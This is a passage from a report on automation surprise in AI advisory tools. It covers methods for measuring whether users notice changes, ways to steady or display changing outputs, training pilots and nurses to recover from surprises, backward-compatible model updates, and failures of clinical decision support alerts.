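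For 50 of the patients, the assistant shows a short note giving the reason whenever its recommendation has changed. For the other 50, it gives no cue. Each set contains 20 changed and 30 unchanged cases, and half of the nurses start with the cued set and the rest with the uncued one. A few unchanged cases in the cued set should carry an irrelevant note, such as "record refreshed", to test whether nurses read the notes or report a change whenever a note appears. The assessor should also swap the patients between the two displays for half of the nurses, in case the changes in one set are easier to spot.

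A separate part of the study tests users returning from a break. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that unexplained updates cause the most trouble for people who were familiar with the old version and confident in it. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), the user's mental model can stay anchored to an earlier state of the system. To test this, the assessor trains nurses on the old version and divides them at random into four groups. Two groups continue to use it and two take four weeks off. One group of each kind then gets a new version without being told. These invented results show the share of recommendations that each group predicts correctly afterwards:

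| | Same version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 85% | 75% |
| Four-week break | 80% | 55% |

The break alone lowers scores by 5 percentage points and the new version alone lowers them by 10, but together they lower scores by 30. Returning users would therefore need more help than either result suggests. Testing a fifth group, trained only on the new version, shows whether that version is simply harder to predict. If these newcomers score 78 per cent, the returning users' experience with the old version is probably misleading them.

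### Scoring the test

Suppose a nurse reports 26 of the 40 planted changes and reports a change in 6 of the 60 unchanged cases. Her hit rate is 65 per cent, and her false-alarm rate is 10 per cent.

The hit rate alone is not enough, because someone who reports a change every time will score 100 per cent. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity called *d′* ("d-prime"):

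*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0.385 for 65 per cent and −1.282 for 10 per cent, so *d′* is 0.385 + 1.282, or about 1.67. A *d′* of 0 means the nurse cannot tell changed cases from unchanged ones.

Another nurse might notice 34 changes but make 18 false reports. Her hit rate is much higher, at 85 per cent, but her false-alarm rate is 30 per cent and her *d′* is only 1.56. She is more willing to report a change but no better at telling the cases apart. This distinction matters when comparing displays, because a design that makes users suspicious can raise the hit rate without making changes easier to detect.

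The overall score can also hide the effect of a cue. The first nurse's results might break down like this:

| | Changes noticed | False reports | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a cue | 17 of 20 | 3 of 30 | 85% | 10% | 2.32 |
| Without a cue | 9 of 20 | 3 of 30 | 45% | 10% | 1.16 |
| Overall | 26 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 65% | 10% | 1.67 |

The cue makes a large difference, but one nurse's results are uncertain. With 40 changes and 60 unchanged cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her *d′* runs from about 1.1 to 2.3. The assessor should calculate a score for each nurse and then compare the averages, because 100 judgements by one person are less informative than judgements by many people. If someone has a rate of 0 or 100 per cent, *z* is infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of reports and 1 to each total.

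Changes are deliberately frequent in this test and are likely to be much rarer on the ward. If only 10 of 1,000 recommendations change there, and the nurse keeps the same hit and false-alarm rates, she will notice 6 or 7 of the changes but make 99 false reports. Only about 6 per cent of her reports will then be right, compared with 81 per cent in the test. In practice she would probably become less willing to report a change, reducing both her false reports and her hits. This is another reason to include the session of ordinary work.

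The result also depends on whether users can explain the changes they notice. If the nurse correctly explains 18 of the 26 changes she noticed, her diagnosis rate is 69 per cent of those she noticed but 45 per cent of all 40. The assessor should report both figures, because users who notice only the easiest changes can have an excellent diagnosis rate among the changes they notice.

### Which measures have been validated

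A measure may give consistent results without measuring automation surprise. The following table separates what researchers have tested from what is only plausible.

| Measure | What researchers have tested | What is only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs | Accuracy falls when random noise makes a simple system less predictable | That good predictions in a test mean fewer surprises at work |
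| Perceived-predictability questionnaire | Answers are consistent and distinguish some systems designed to differ in predictability | That users who feel able to predict a tool will notice when it changes |
| SAGAT and SPAM | Both can predict performance | That they measure awareness of the tool as well as they measure awareness of the situation |
| Planted changes | The assessor knows what changed, so can score detection directly | That people detect rare, real changes as often as planted ones |
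| Eye tracking and pupil size | Researchers have compared physiological signals with direct measures of awareness | That a particular signal identifies surprise in a busy workplace |
| Surprise ratings, replays and logs | They record reported feelings, recalled thoughts and actions | That any of them alone can count surprises |

The evidence for the questionnaire comes from Schuff and colleagues' own two studies. In the first, 200 people rated five versions of an invented program that sorted coloured shapes into classes. Their ratings differed significantly for six of the ten pairs of versions, and the other four pairs were designed to be more alike. The questionnaire therefore detects large differences in predictability, at least when people have no opinion of their own about the right answer. Users of advisory tools usually do have an opinion, so the questionnaire's failure to detect noise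 in the sentence classifier is a serious limitation for those tools.

SAGAT and SPAM have a much longer record. Pausing the simulation to ask questions, as SAGAT does, has generally revealed differences between test conditions more reliably than asking them during the run, as SPAM does, but the two methods have predicted performance about equally well. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and performance, so an assessor who wants to know whether a new display leads to better decisions has to measure the decisions as well.

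## Steadying the output, showing changes and preparing users

Developers can reduce automation surprise by making a tool's output change less often, by making its changes easier to notice and explain, or by preparing users for them. However, a steadier output may be out of date, a notice takes attention from other work, and training cannot cover a change that nobody foresaw. The right choice depends on why the output changes. Steadying a warning makes sense if it flickers because of small errors in the radar data, but it does not help a controller whose colleague has hidden the warning with a filter.

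### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose a tool estimates the probability of a conflict between two aircraft and shows an alert whenever the estimate is at least 0.5. Seven successive estimates lie fairly close to that threshold, and the alert turns on or off five times. The table compares four ways of steadying the alert, using the same estimates.

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
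| Estimate | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Single threshold of 0.5 | off | on | off | on | off | on | on |
| On at 0.6, off at 0.4 | off | off | off | off | off | off | on |
| On at 0.5, off at 0.4 | off | on | on | on | on | on | on |
| Smoothed estimate, threshold of 0.5 | off | off | off | off | off | on | on |
| Minimum display of three updates | off | on | on | on | off | on | on |

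Hysteresis means using a higher threshold to switch an alert on than to switch it off. If the alert switches on at 0.6 and off at 0.4, it changes only once, but it appears at the seventh update instead of the second.

The delay from hysteresis is unacceptable if it leaves the user too little time to check the alert, act on it and let the action take effect. Suppose a controller needs six minutes for this, and without hysteresis the first alert would come eight minutes before the conflict. If hysteresis delays the alert by five updates, a tool that updates every 12 seconds will alert her one minute later, leaving seven minutes. A tool that updates every 30 seconds will leave only five and a half, which is too little. With the same five-update delay, a hospital risk score that updates hourly would raise the alarm five hours late.

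Some alerts would never appear. If the estimate had peaked at 0.55, for example, the tool with the higher threshold would not have shown one. This is a serious fault if the developer chose 0.5 because users ought to act above it.

It is often better to leave the upper threshold unchanged and reduce only the lower one. If the alert turns on at 0.5 and off at 0.4, it again changes once, but at the second update, so there is no delay. However, false alerts last longer, because the estimate has to fall below 0.4 before they disappear. Developers should probably prefer this version when a late alert is worse than a lingering one, and raise the upper threshold only when unnecessary alerts are the bigger problem.

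Either version can cause a new surprise. Two patients may both have an estimated risk of 0.45, but only one has an alert, because his estimate was higher an hour ago. The tool treats the same estimate in two ways, so by definition it now has a mode. A small mark beside an alert that stays on only because of the lower threshold would let the user tell the two patients apart.

### Smoothing, minimum display times and freezing

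Smoothing mixes each new estimate with the earlier ones. In the table, each displayed value is 30 per cent of the newest estimate plus 70 per cent of the previous displayed value. The displayed value rises from 0.45 to 0.54 and crosses 0.5 once, at the sixth update.

Unlike hysteresis, smoothing also delays the response to a sudden, large change. If the estimate jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 and stays there, hysteresis with an upper threshold of 0.6 switches the alert on immediately. The smoothed value rises to 0.38, 0.51, 0.59 and then 0.66, so it needs four updates to pass 0.6. A single event would look to users like a steady deterioration. Smoothing therefore suits estimates whose revisions are mostly noise, and the developer should first test whether the revisions are justified.

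A minimum display time keeps an alert on the screen for a set period after it appears. It causes no delay, and it helps with messages that would otherwise vanish before anyone could read them. In the example, however, it only reduces the number of changes from five to three. It also leaves some alerts on the screen after the tool has stopped predicting a conflict, so the display should mark these as expired.

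Freezing stops the changes for a time. It suits plans better than estimates, because people have to coordinate their work around a plan, and a slightly worse plan that doesn't change may be easier to carry out. The arrival manager's freeze horizon fixes landing times in this way, although flights taking off nearby can still force a revision. European arrival managers typically fix their decisions 30 to 40 minutes before landing, according to Tielrooij. He suggests adjusting the horizon to current conditions, so that the system fixes the landing order early when its predictions are accurate and waits when they are not. It can estimate their accuracy from past errors for similar flights, whichever system made the predictions.

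Freezing an estimate of danger is much riskier. The airline's display kept showing MH370 on its planned track after the data had stopped, and a frozen risk score could mislead in the same way. If a developer must freeze such a score, the tool should keep calculating in the background, show when the displayed value was calculated, and update the display as soon as the new value would change the user's decision.

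Steadying an output that varies randomly between runs need not cause a delay. Suppose a language model answers "yes" to a question in 80 per cent of runs and "no" in the rest. Two single runs will disagree 32 per cent of the time. If the tool runs the model five times and shows the majority answer, two majority answers will disagree only 11 per cent of the time. This takes five times as much computing, and it won't correct a mistake the model makes consistently. A developer could also remove the randomness by fixing the model's random draw, but the user would get the same arbitrary answer every time and never learn that the model could easily have given the other one.

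This arithmetic shows how each method affects the output. It can't show whether users are surprised less often, and they may not be, because people expect rare changes less. Some changes will remain after any amount of steadying, and users still have to notice them.

### Why people miss visible changes

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change, even a large one. When something on a screen changes, the flicker usually draws the eye. If the user is looking away at that moment, or many things are moving at once, the flicker doesn't draw the eye. The user can then discover the change only by comparing the screen with their memory of how it looked before.

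The pilot studies found that people can also look straight at a change without noticing it, so just displaying the information may not help.

Displays that show only the current state make the problem worse, because users have to work out for themselves what has changed. In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John (2005) describe two experiments with CHEX ("Change History Explicit"), a tool they developed to detect changes automatically for naval crews who monitor aircraft. It lists every significant change in a table beside the map, with the time, the aircraft and the kind of change. Users can sort the table and select a line to highlight that aircraft on the map.

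In the first experiment, undergraduates watched 13 or 40 simulated aircraft and reported threatening changes in attributes such as course or speed. They did this both while monitoring and after a minute of mental arithmetic. With an ordinary display, they correctly identified only 34 per cent of the critical changes. They had also overestimated their ability, since their confidence fell by 26 per cent after they tried the task.

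A plain list of changes improved performance, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not improve it further. Because the circles all looked the same, they showed where something had changed but not what the change was. On the crowded display, users identified changes 80 per cent faster with CHEX than with the ordinary display, and 40 per cent faster than with the circles.

The second experiment compared CHEX with an instant replay, which let participants watch the period they had missed at 20 times normal speed.

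| Display | Significant changes detected |
|---|---|
| Ordinary display | 60% |
| Replay | 60% |
| Replay with changes marked | Nearly 80% |
| CHEX | 100% |

A replay seems a natural way to catch up, but participants missed as many changes in it as they did in real time.

### When a list of changes makes things worse

The participants in those experiments had little to do except find changes. *Supporting dynamic change detection* reports an experiment in which researchers in Canada gave users a copy of CHEX and other work to do. Fifty-one students defended a simulated ship. They had to classify the aircraft around it by threat, rank the hostile ones by urgency and fire missiles at them, while watching for aircraft that had turned hostile.

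Students with CHEX missed 14.9 per cent of the critical changes and those without it missed 13.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the group with CHEX more often looked at a change without detecting it, found the work more mentally demanding, and let significantly more hostile aircraft hit the ship. They spent only about 2 per cent of the time looking at the list.

The researchers then gave 39 other students the same simulation with change detection as the only task. This time, the students with CHEX missed far fewer changes than those without it, responded faster and found the task less demanding. They looked at the list 11.5 per cent of the time.

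The list's contents may explain much of the difference. In each four-minute scenario, 25 of the 33 changes were unimportant, and the table displayed them just like the eight critical ones. A student aiming a missile had to read several lines to find out whether any mattered. The paper suggests putting the most important changes at the top, or showing changes on the radar itself so that users don't have to look elsewhere. It adds that automatic ranking would sometimes be wrong and that users might trust it too much or too little.

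A full list therefore suits someone whose task is to review changes, such as an analyst who checks each morning which sales forecasts moved overnight. A nurse or controller with other urgent work needs a much shorter list. Developers should test any list while users do their normal work, because a test of change detection alone could favor the wrong list.

### Cues to touch and peripheral vision

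Another way to help busy users is to announce a change through a sense they are not already using. Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good vibrations*, tested this with mode changes that pilots had not commanded. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) gives the main figures. Twenty-one flight instructors flew a simulator. A third were alerted to mode changes by the usual visual display, a third by a vibration on the wrist and a third by both. Those with only the visual display noticed 83 per cent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all. In one case, the vibration cut the response time from about five seconds to two.

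The pilots knew they had to report mode changes, so 83 per cent is probably higher than the rate on an ordinary flight. Each group also had only seven pilots. But the vibrations didn't interfere with the visual tasks, and their advantage was greatest when the pilots were busiest, which is when users of advisory tools most need a better cue.

Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, tested two visual cues that pilots could notice out of the corner of the eye. Sarter (2001), in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, describes them as a more conspicuous version of the usual mode label and a strip of light along the bottom of both screens. Both improved detection and response times, but pilots still missed a considerable number of changes when their workload was high. A later experiment suggested that this was partly because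 people notice such cues less when the background is moving and has a similar colour, as it often does on cockpit displays.

The cues could also indicate which of two kinds of mode change had occurred, either by their colour or by which side of the wrist vibrated. Pilots confused the two kinds in one of 576 mode changes with the peripheral visual cues and in seven of 168 with the vibrations.

These results apply most directly to signaling a few urgent changes in a setting where touch is otherwise unused. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration while the arm receiving it was busy, and a nurse whose pager already vibrates for every call may not recognize a vibration about a risk score. Sarter also warns that people who expect information through one sense are slower to detect it through another.

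When users select modes themselves, physical feedback can prevent mistakes. In *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, people edited text in a program that had separate modes for typing and for giving commands. A visual indicator of the mode and a foot pedal for changing it both reduced errors, but the pedal was more effective. An advisory tool could similarly apply a filter only while the user holds down a key, which would make the filter hard to forget. This won't work for modes that the tool changes by itself, or for filters that have to stay on all day.

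### A change notice for an AI adviser

A vibration can tell users that something changed, but they also need to know what changed and why. A good change notice gives the old output, the new one, the input or rule responsible, and the time. For the hospital assistant that sorts patients into "see now" and "routine check", three notices might contain the following:

| | New reading | Missing data | New threshold |
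|---|---|---|---|
| Old output | Routine check | See now | Routine check |
| New output | See now | Routine check, from a simpler calculation | See now |
| Responsible | Heart rate rose from 88 to 121 | No laboratory results since 08:10 | Risk needed for "see now" lowered from 20 to 15 per cent |
| Time | 14:05 | 14:00 | 07:00, for all patients |

The third row shows the nurse that the patient may be no better and that the assistant has less information about him. Without that row, she could easily take the second notice for good news.

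The tool can find the cause automatically with the same reruns an assessor would use. If only a combination of changes explains the new output, the notice should list all of them. If the answer varies when nothing has changed, the notice should state that there is no new information.

Developers should not ask a language model to explain from memory why an output changed. It may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the change, and the user could not easily tell. The model can put the result of the rerun into plain words, as long as the tool also displays the values.

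### Which changes deserve a notice

An obvious objection is that hospitals and control rooms already have too many alerts, and each notice adds another. The experiment with the simulated ship supports this objection, since even a silent list made users' work harder. A notice should therefore interrupt the user only if all of these are true:

- The change affects what the user should do.
- The user has seen or acted on the old output.
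- Waiting until the user next looks at the case would leave too little time.

If only the first is true, the change belongs in a short list that the user can read when convenient. The tool can log changes that don't affect any decision. If a patient newly needs attention and nobody has looked at the earlier recommendation, the tool should raise an ordinary alert, because there is no old expectation to correct.

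On a ward with 30 patients and hourly updates, the assistant makes 720 estimates a day. Perhaps 300 of them differ visibly from the previous estimate, but only 24 change the recommendation. In ten of those 24 cases, a nurse has read the old recommendation and the patient cannot wait until the nurse's next round. The rule would produce ten interruptions, 14 lines in the list and 276 entries in the log. These figures are invented, but a developer can calculate the real ones from stored cases before anyone uses the tool.

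The rule has to cover warnings that disappear as well as those that appear. When one cause, such as a failed data feed, affects many cases, the tool should issue a single notice for all of them. It should also keep a visible mark on the affected outputs, including those that have not changed.

How a notice interrupts users also matters. Sarter describes a 1999 study by McFarlane in which people who were interrupted immediately handled the interruption promptly but made more mistakes in the task they had been doing. When people could negotiate the timing, they were more accurate in continuous tasks but sometimes dealt with the interruption too late. A tool could let users postpone a notice for as long as they can still act on it.

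### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

Some developers hope to prevent surprises by showing in advance how uncertain an estimate is. A controller who can see that two landing times are uncertain should be less surprised when the flights change places. Tielrooij added this information to the timeline that arrival managers normally display. He found no advantage in any of his three experiments, two with a single timeline and one with several runways.

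Participants had difficulty understanding what the display meant. Tielrooij thinks this is partly due to the task itself, because users who are shown uncertainty have to imagine several ways the traffic could develop and how likely each one is, instead of predicting one. The experiments used theoretical uncertainties. When he applied the display to real prediction errors from 2014, the errors were so large that the display would have offered little useful information more than 30 minutes ahead.

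A simpler display has had better results. In 1988, Sorkin and colleagues developed "likelihood alarms", which tell the user whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. According to Sarter, these are better than on-off alarms at helping people with a high workload decide whether to interrupt what they are doing. The results may differ because three words about one event are much easier to use than a range of times for every flight. The tasks also differed in other ways, so developers should test even a simple display.

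Explanations also have a mixed record. Those in Hong and Roth's experiment barely improved people's predictions, but the linked display in the Delft experiment helped people diagnose faults in complex traffic. An assessor should therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps users predict the next change and make better decisions, and give little weight to how much they like it.

### What training can and cannot do

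Training can correct a specific false belief. Boeing research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) found that some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the programmed flight plan. An instructor can explain the exceptions in a few minutes. Without this training, a pilot might discover them only when the aircraft fails to level off.

Airlines have tried for decades to solve mode confusion with training and procedures. A working group set up by regulators and industry reviewed the results in a report that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, published in 2013. Since an earlier review in 1996, manufacturers had improved some displays, instructors had emphasised modes more, and some airlines had told pilots to call out every mode change. The group judged these measures only partially successful. Investigators had cited mode selection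 errors in 27 per cent of the accidents the group reviewed.

Observers' notes from ordinary flights showed that crews could follow the procedures for calling out and checking modes and still become confused. Crews avoided confusion by knowing more than the procedures required and discussing beforehand what the automation would do. Several airlines said they had concentrated so much on naming the modes that pilots paid too little attention to where the aircraft was going.

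Anticipation is sensible to practise, although these notes don't prove that teaching it would give other crews the same success. Crews who plan ahead may simply be better pilots. Users of an advisory tool can work through stored cases and predict what it will recommend if a data feed fails or somebody changes a filter, instead of memorizing its modes. They can then compare their predictions with the actual output to find where their mental model was wrong.

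The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which brings together US regulators and the aviation industry, wrote of these errors that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training" (quoted in *Models of Automation Surprise*). It accepted that training could improve, but concluded that systems this complex also needed other remedies.

Nobody can train users for every combination of events, and people may fail to apply what they know in an unfamiliar situation, as Sarter and Woods found with the aborted take-off. Training also can't supply information missing from the screen, and it goes out of date when a supplier changes the tool.

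### What pilots report about recovery methods

Airlines also teach pilots how to recover from surprises, since some will always remain. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed pilots at a large European airline that had introduced a "Reset Method" in 2017. Once the aircraft is under control, the pilot announces a reset, sits back from the instruments, breathes slowly, tenses and relaxes their muscles, and checks on the other pilot. The crew then call out what they observe before drawing conclusions.

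Of the 239 pilots who replied, 217 had experienced startle or surprise in flight, and 85 of these (39 per cent) had used the method. Most of the 217 felt at least a little better prepared because of it. Of the 85 who had used it, 71 considered it moderately or very useful, and the benefit they rated highest was lower stress. They used some steps more than others. About 70 per cent had checked on their colleague or taken deep breaths, but only 22 per cent had announced the reset.

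The most common reason for not using the method was unfamiliarity, partly because some of the events happened before the airline introduced it. The second most common was the need to act urgently. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the "startle paradox", because the method is hardest to use when it would help most. They suggest shortening it and teaching pilots where it fits into emergency procedures.

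Pilots also rated how useful the method would be in eight imagined situations. They rated it among the least useful for automation surprise, although they thought it would be easy to use there. They rated it among the most useful for a lightning strike and a failure without a clear cause. Perhaps pilots expect most automation surprises to end quickly, as many did in the Dutch survey, and see little need to calm down first.

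The survey is good evidence of what pilots think of the method, but much weaker evidence of how well it works. Only about 7 per cent of the airline's pilots replied, instructors were overrepresented, and two members of the research team worked for the airline. For someone at a desk, the breathing exercises are probably the least important part of the method. Establishing what has been observed before trying to explain it is more useful, because a surprised user can easily accept the first explanation that comes to mind.

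### What to do when a tool has just surprised you

A user can adapt this approach to an advisory tool:

1. Protect the person or process at risk. If a decision can't wait, take the safer option without relying on the new output.
2. Note the old output, the new one and the time, before deciding why it changed.
3. Check the situation through a source that doesn't depend on the tool, for example by examining the patient or asking the pilot.
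4. Look at the mode, the active filters and the age of the data, and see whether other cases changed at the same moment.
5. Decide whether to use the output, allow for its fault or set it aside. If the cause is still unknown, tell whoever takes over the case.
6. Report the change with both outputs, so that somebody can replay it.

If the controller's warning vanished, she would keep her planned turn ready and check on the radar whether the aircraft were still converging before looking for a filter that might have hidden the warning. If they were still converging, she could turn one of them without knowing why the warning had disappeared.

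The sequence is short enough to fit on a card, but users should rehearse it with stored cases, including one where they have too little time to complete all the steps. Pilots' experience with the Reset Method suggests that without rehearsal, people will skip the sequence under pressure.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The table shows which remedies suit each cause of a changed output. Where steadying is not recommended, it would hide the change without removing its cause.

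| Cause | Steadying | Showing | Preparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Avoid | Keep the mode visible beside the output, and give a separate cue when the tool changes it | Practise predicting the output in each mode |
| New data | Use hysteresis or smoothing if most revisions are noise; freeze plans that people are already carrying out | Give the old and new outputs and the input responsible | Teach the normal size of a revision |
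| Missing or stale data, replaced by a projection | Avoid | Show the age of the last real observation, and mark projected values | Practise checking the age of the data first |
| New rule, threshold or model version | Avoid | Issue one notice for all affected cases, with release notes for those who need details | Let users try familiar cases on the new version before it goes live |
| Random variation between runs | Average several runs or take the majority answer | Show how much the answers vary | Teach users that a second answer is not a correction |
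| Adaptation to the user | Limit how far the tool can adapt without the user's agreement | List what it has learned to hide or rank lower | Compare the output regularly with that of an empty profile |

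## Changing the model or rules behind the advice

A more accurate version of an advisory tool can lead its users to worse decisions. People who work with a tool for months learn where they can rely on it and where they have to check. An update can make that knowledge wrong even though the tool's outputs still look normal. Notices and training help users adjust, and developers can also limit the harm by controlling which cases change.

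### Why better advice can lead to worse decisions

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose tool predicts which discharged patients will return to hospital. The tool is right 95 per cent of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

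Suppose a clinician sees 1,000 patients. The old version of her decision-support tool makes 50 mistakes, all on younger patients, whom she assesses correctly herself. The new version makes 20 mistakes, all on elderly patients, for whom she accepts its advice. The tool now makes fewer mistakes, but her wrong decisions rise from 0 to 20.

Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game played by workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. A simulated AI called Marvin labelled 150 objects as defective or not. For each object, the player could accept Marvin's label or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so a player who always accepted would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin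 got wrong, such as blue squares. The correct labels were random, so players could not learn to do the task themselves.

After 75 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For one group of players, the pattern of mistakes stayed the same. For another, the update was compatible with what they had learned; for example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For a third group, the update introduced mistakes on objects that Marvin had got right before.

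The compatible update improved the players' results. With the incompatible update, their results were worse than with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

The size of the payments helps explain this. A player who knew exactly when Marvin was right could earn at most 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, the higher accuracy was worth at most 15 cents, less than the 16 cents a player lost by accepting one wrong recommendation. Bansal and colleagues chose a high penalty to imitate high-stakes work. With a smaller penalty, an incompatible update might still be worthwhile.

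Players also saw the result of every decision immediately, and their performance stabilised again before the game ended. A doctor who learns weeks later whether a patient returned to hospital would probably take much longer to adjust to an update. The game shows that an incompatible update can do harm, but it doesn't measure how much harm one would do in a hospital.

### Compatibility and negative flips

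The compatibility of an update is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. A case that goes from right to wrong is a negative flip. Suppose a developer runs both versions on the same 1,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

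Accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent over 1,000 cases. The new model correctly classifies 740 of the 800 cases that the old model classified correctly, so compatibility is 92.5 per cent. It misclassifies the other 60, which gives a negative flip rate of 6 per cent of all cases, as *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the measure for image classifiers.

Researchers use different denominators. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the number of cases that the old version got right, here 800, which gives 7.5 per cent. Comparing two published rates therefore requires checking the denominator of each.

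The two accuracy figures alone don't determine the number of negative flips. With 800 and 850 correct answers, there could be anywhere from 0 to 150. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, the new version would get wrong about 15 per cent of the 800 questions the old version got right, or 120, which is twice the 60 in the table.

Overall compatibility can also be misleading for a particular user. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if the new version gives correct advice in every case where the user trusted the old one and it was right. Suppose 50 of the 800 cases the old version got right were dialysis patients, and the new version gets 25 of them wrong. A nurse on the dialysis ward would experience a compatibility of 50 per cent, rather than the overall 92.5 per cent.

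An update can also cause trouble when it replaces one wrong answer with another. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue in *MUSCLE* that users develop ways of coping with a model's mistakes. For example, a clerk who knows that a tool reads handwritten 7s as 1s may check every 1 it reports. If a new version reads 7s as 9s instead, it is no less accurate, but his check no longer catches the errors. Echterhoff and colleagues therefore propose a broader measure that includes cases where both versions are wrong in different ways.

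### How often updates break correct answers

Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates to tools that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. They trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, using two types of model. The new versions were always better at ranking people by risk, but their compatibility with the old versions was only 40 to 76 per cent.

The lowest compatibility figure, 40 per cent, needs careful interpretation. If the old version was right in 70 per cent of cases, both versions were right in only 28 per cent. Even if the new version corrected all of the old one's mistakes, it would be right in only 58 per cent. So either the old version was right in less than about 63 per cent of cases, or the new one gave worse yes-or-no answers overall despite ranking people better. The increase from 200 examples to 5,000 is also larger than in most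 updates. These simulations show that ordinary training does not preserve compatibility, but their percentages are a poor forecast for a typical release.

Language models can also get worse on some questions when an update raises their average accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two versions of a small model, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, ten times each. Accuracy rose from 44.9 to 47.7 per cent. Qwen 3 did better on 306 questions and worse on 254, by more than random variation would explain. Among these questions, the median change was nine answers out of ten. In law, it did worse on more questions than it did better on, which a lawyer could not have learned from the average.

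Answers vary at random, so running each question once is a poor way to find such changes. In a similar comparison of two Llama models, one run of each version missed 42 per cent of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25 per cent of the changes it found were random variation. These percentages are approximate because Cacioli gives conflicting totals for the Llama questions that changed, 426 and 591. All four models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for the largest current models.

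### Training a compatible update

A developer can train a new version to avoid negative flips. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, called the loss:

*total loss* = *loss on all cases* + λ × *loss on the cases the old version got right*

When λ is 1, the penalty for a mistake doubles if the old version got that case right. A higher λ makes the update more compatible but can reduce its accuracy. In the simulations, developers could usually gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but the last gains reduced accuracy considerably. Developers can also train the new version to imitate the old one, but it may learn the old version's mistakes too.

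Echterhoff and colleagues developed a method for reducing negative flips in language models that a company has adapted to one task, such as summarising conversations. They train a small add-on to the new model. Training pulls it towards the new model where it predicts the next word fragment correctly, and towards the old model where it doesn't. This reduced negative flips by 40 per cent at best, for example when updating from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Because this is the best result and those models date from 2023, the figure is mainly a sign that the method can work. *FlipGuard* (2024) addresses negative flips that appear when developers train a language model on people's preferences.

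Developers could also tailor an update to what each user has learned. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tested this using groups from a data set, such as husbands and wives, as stand-ins for users. Results depended on the method and the group. On average, the eight methods ranged from 6.4 per cent worse than the unpersonalised update to 10.2 per cent better. Personalised updates would also give colleagues different versions, which could surprise them when they compare the advice they receive.

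A third approach is to keep the old version running and send it the cases that the new one is likely to get wrong, which requires a way to recognise them. Sheng and Lu tested several signals, including the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's, on six updates of small language models. No signal was best in every test. On one set of multiple-choice questions, low confidence correctly picked out the negative flip from a pair of cases 82 to 85 per cent of the time if the researchers already knew which answers the old model had got right. A tool in use would not have that knowledge, and without it the figure fell to 59 to 63 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

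Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10 per cent of cases back to the old model. This clearly helped in only one of the three examples they describe, a set of 164 programming problems, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points, or about three problems. In the other two, the old model introduced about as many errors as it corrected, or more. Users would also have to use a tool that switches between two versions, each with its own pattern of mistakes.

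### Clinical alerts that stopped or misfired

Most alerts in hospital record systems follow written rules rather than a learned model, but small changes elsewhere in the system can break them. In 2016, Adam Wright and others described four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. An alert reminding doctors to test the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug, stopped working properly after another system changed the drug's internal code. The alert still checked for the old code. An accidental edit stopped a reminder to screen children for lead. A software upgrade set off many false alerts, and a fault in an external drug classification service led the system to suggest drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking one.

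The amiodarone alert continued for patients whose records contained the old code, so the number of alerts fell gradually as new patients replaced those patients. Such a mismatch between what doctors expect and what the system does can last for years, because doctors assume that the system would have reminded them.

Wright and his co-authors concluded that such malfunctions were widespread and that hospitals' tests, monitoring and feedback were "inadequate to detect CDSS malfunctions before they reach users", as *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis, quotes them. (CDSS stands for clinical decision support system.)

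Newer cases have similar causes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine failures at various healthcare organisations that involved how a patient takes a medicine. Some produced false alerts, and others suppressed alerts that should have appeared. A common cause was a list of routes that included some by which little of the drug reaches the rest of the body, so an alert meant for tablets could appear for eye drops, for example.

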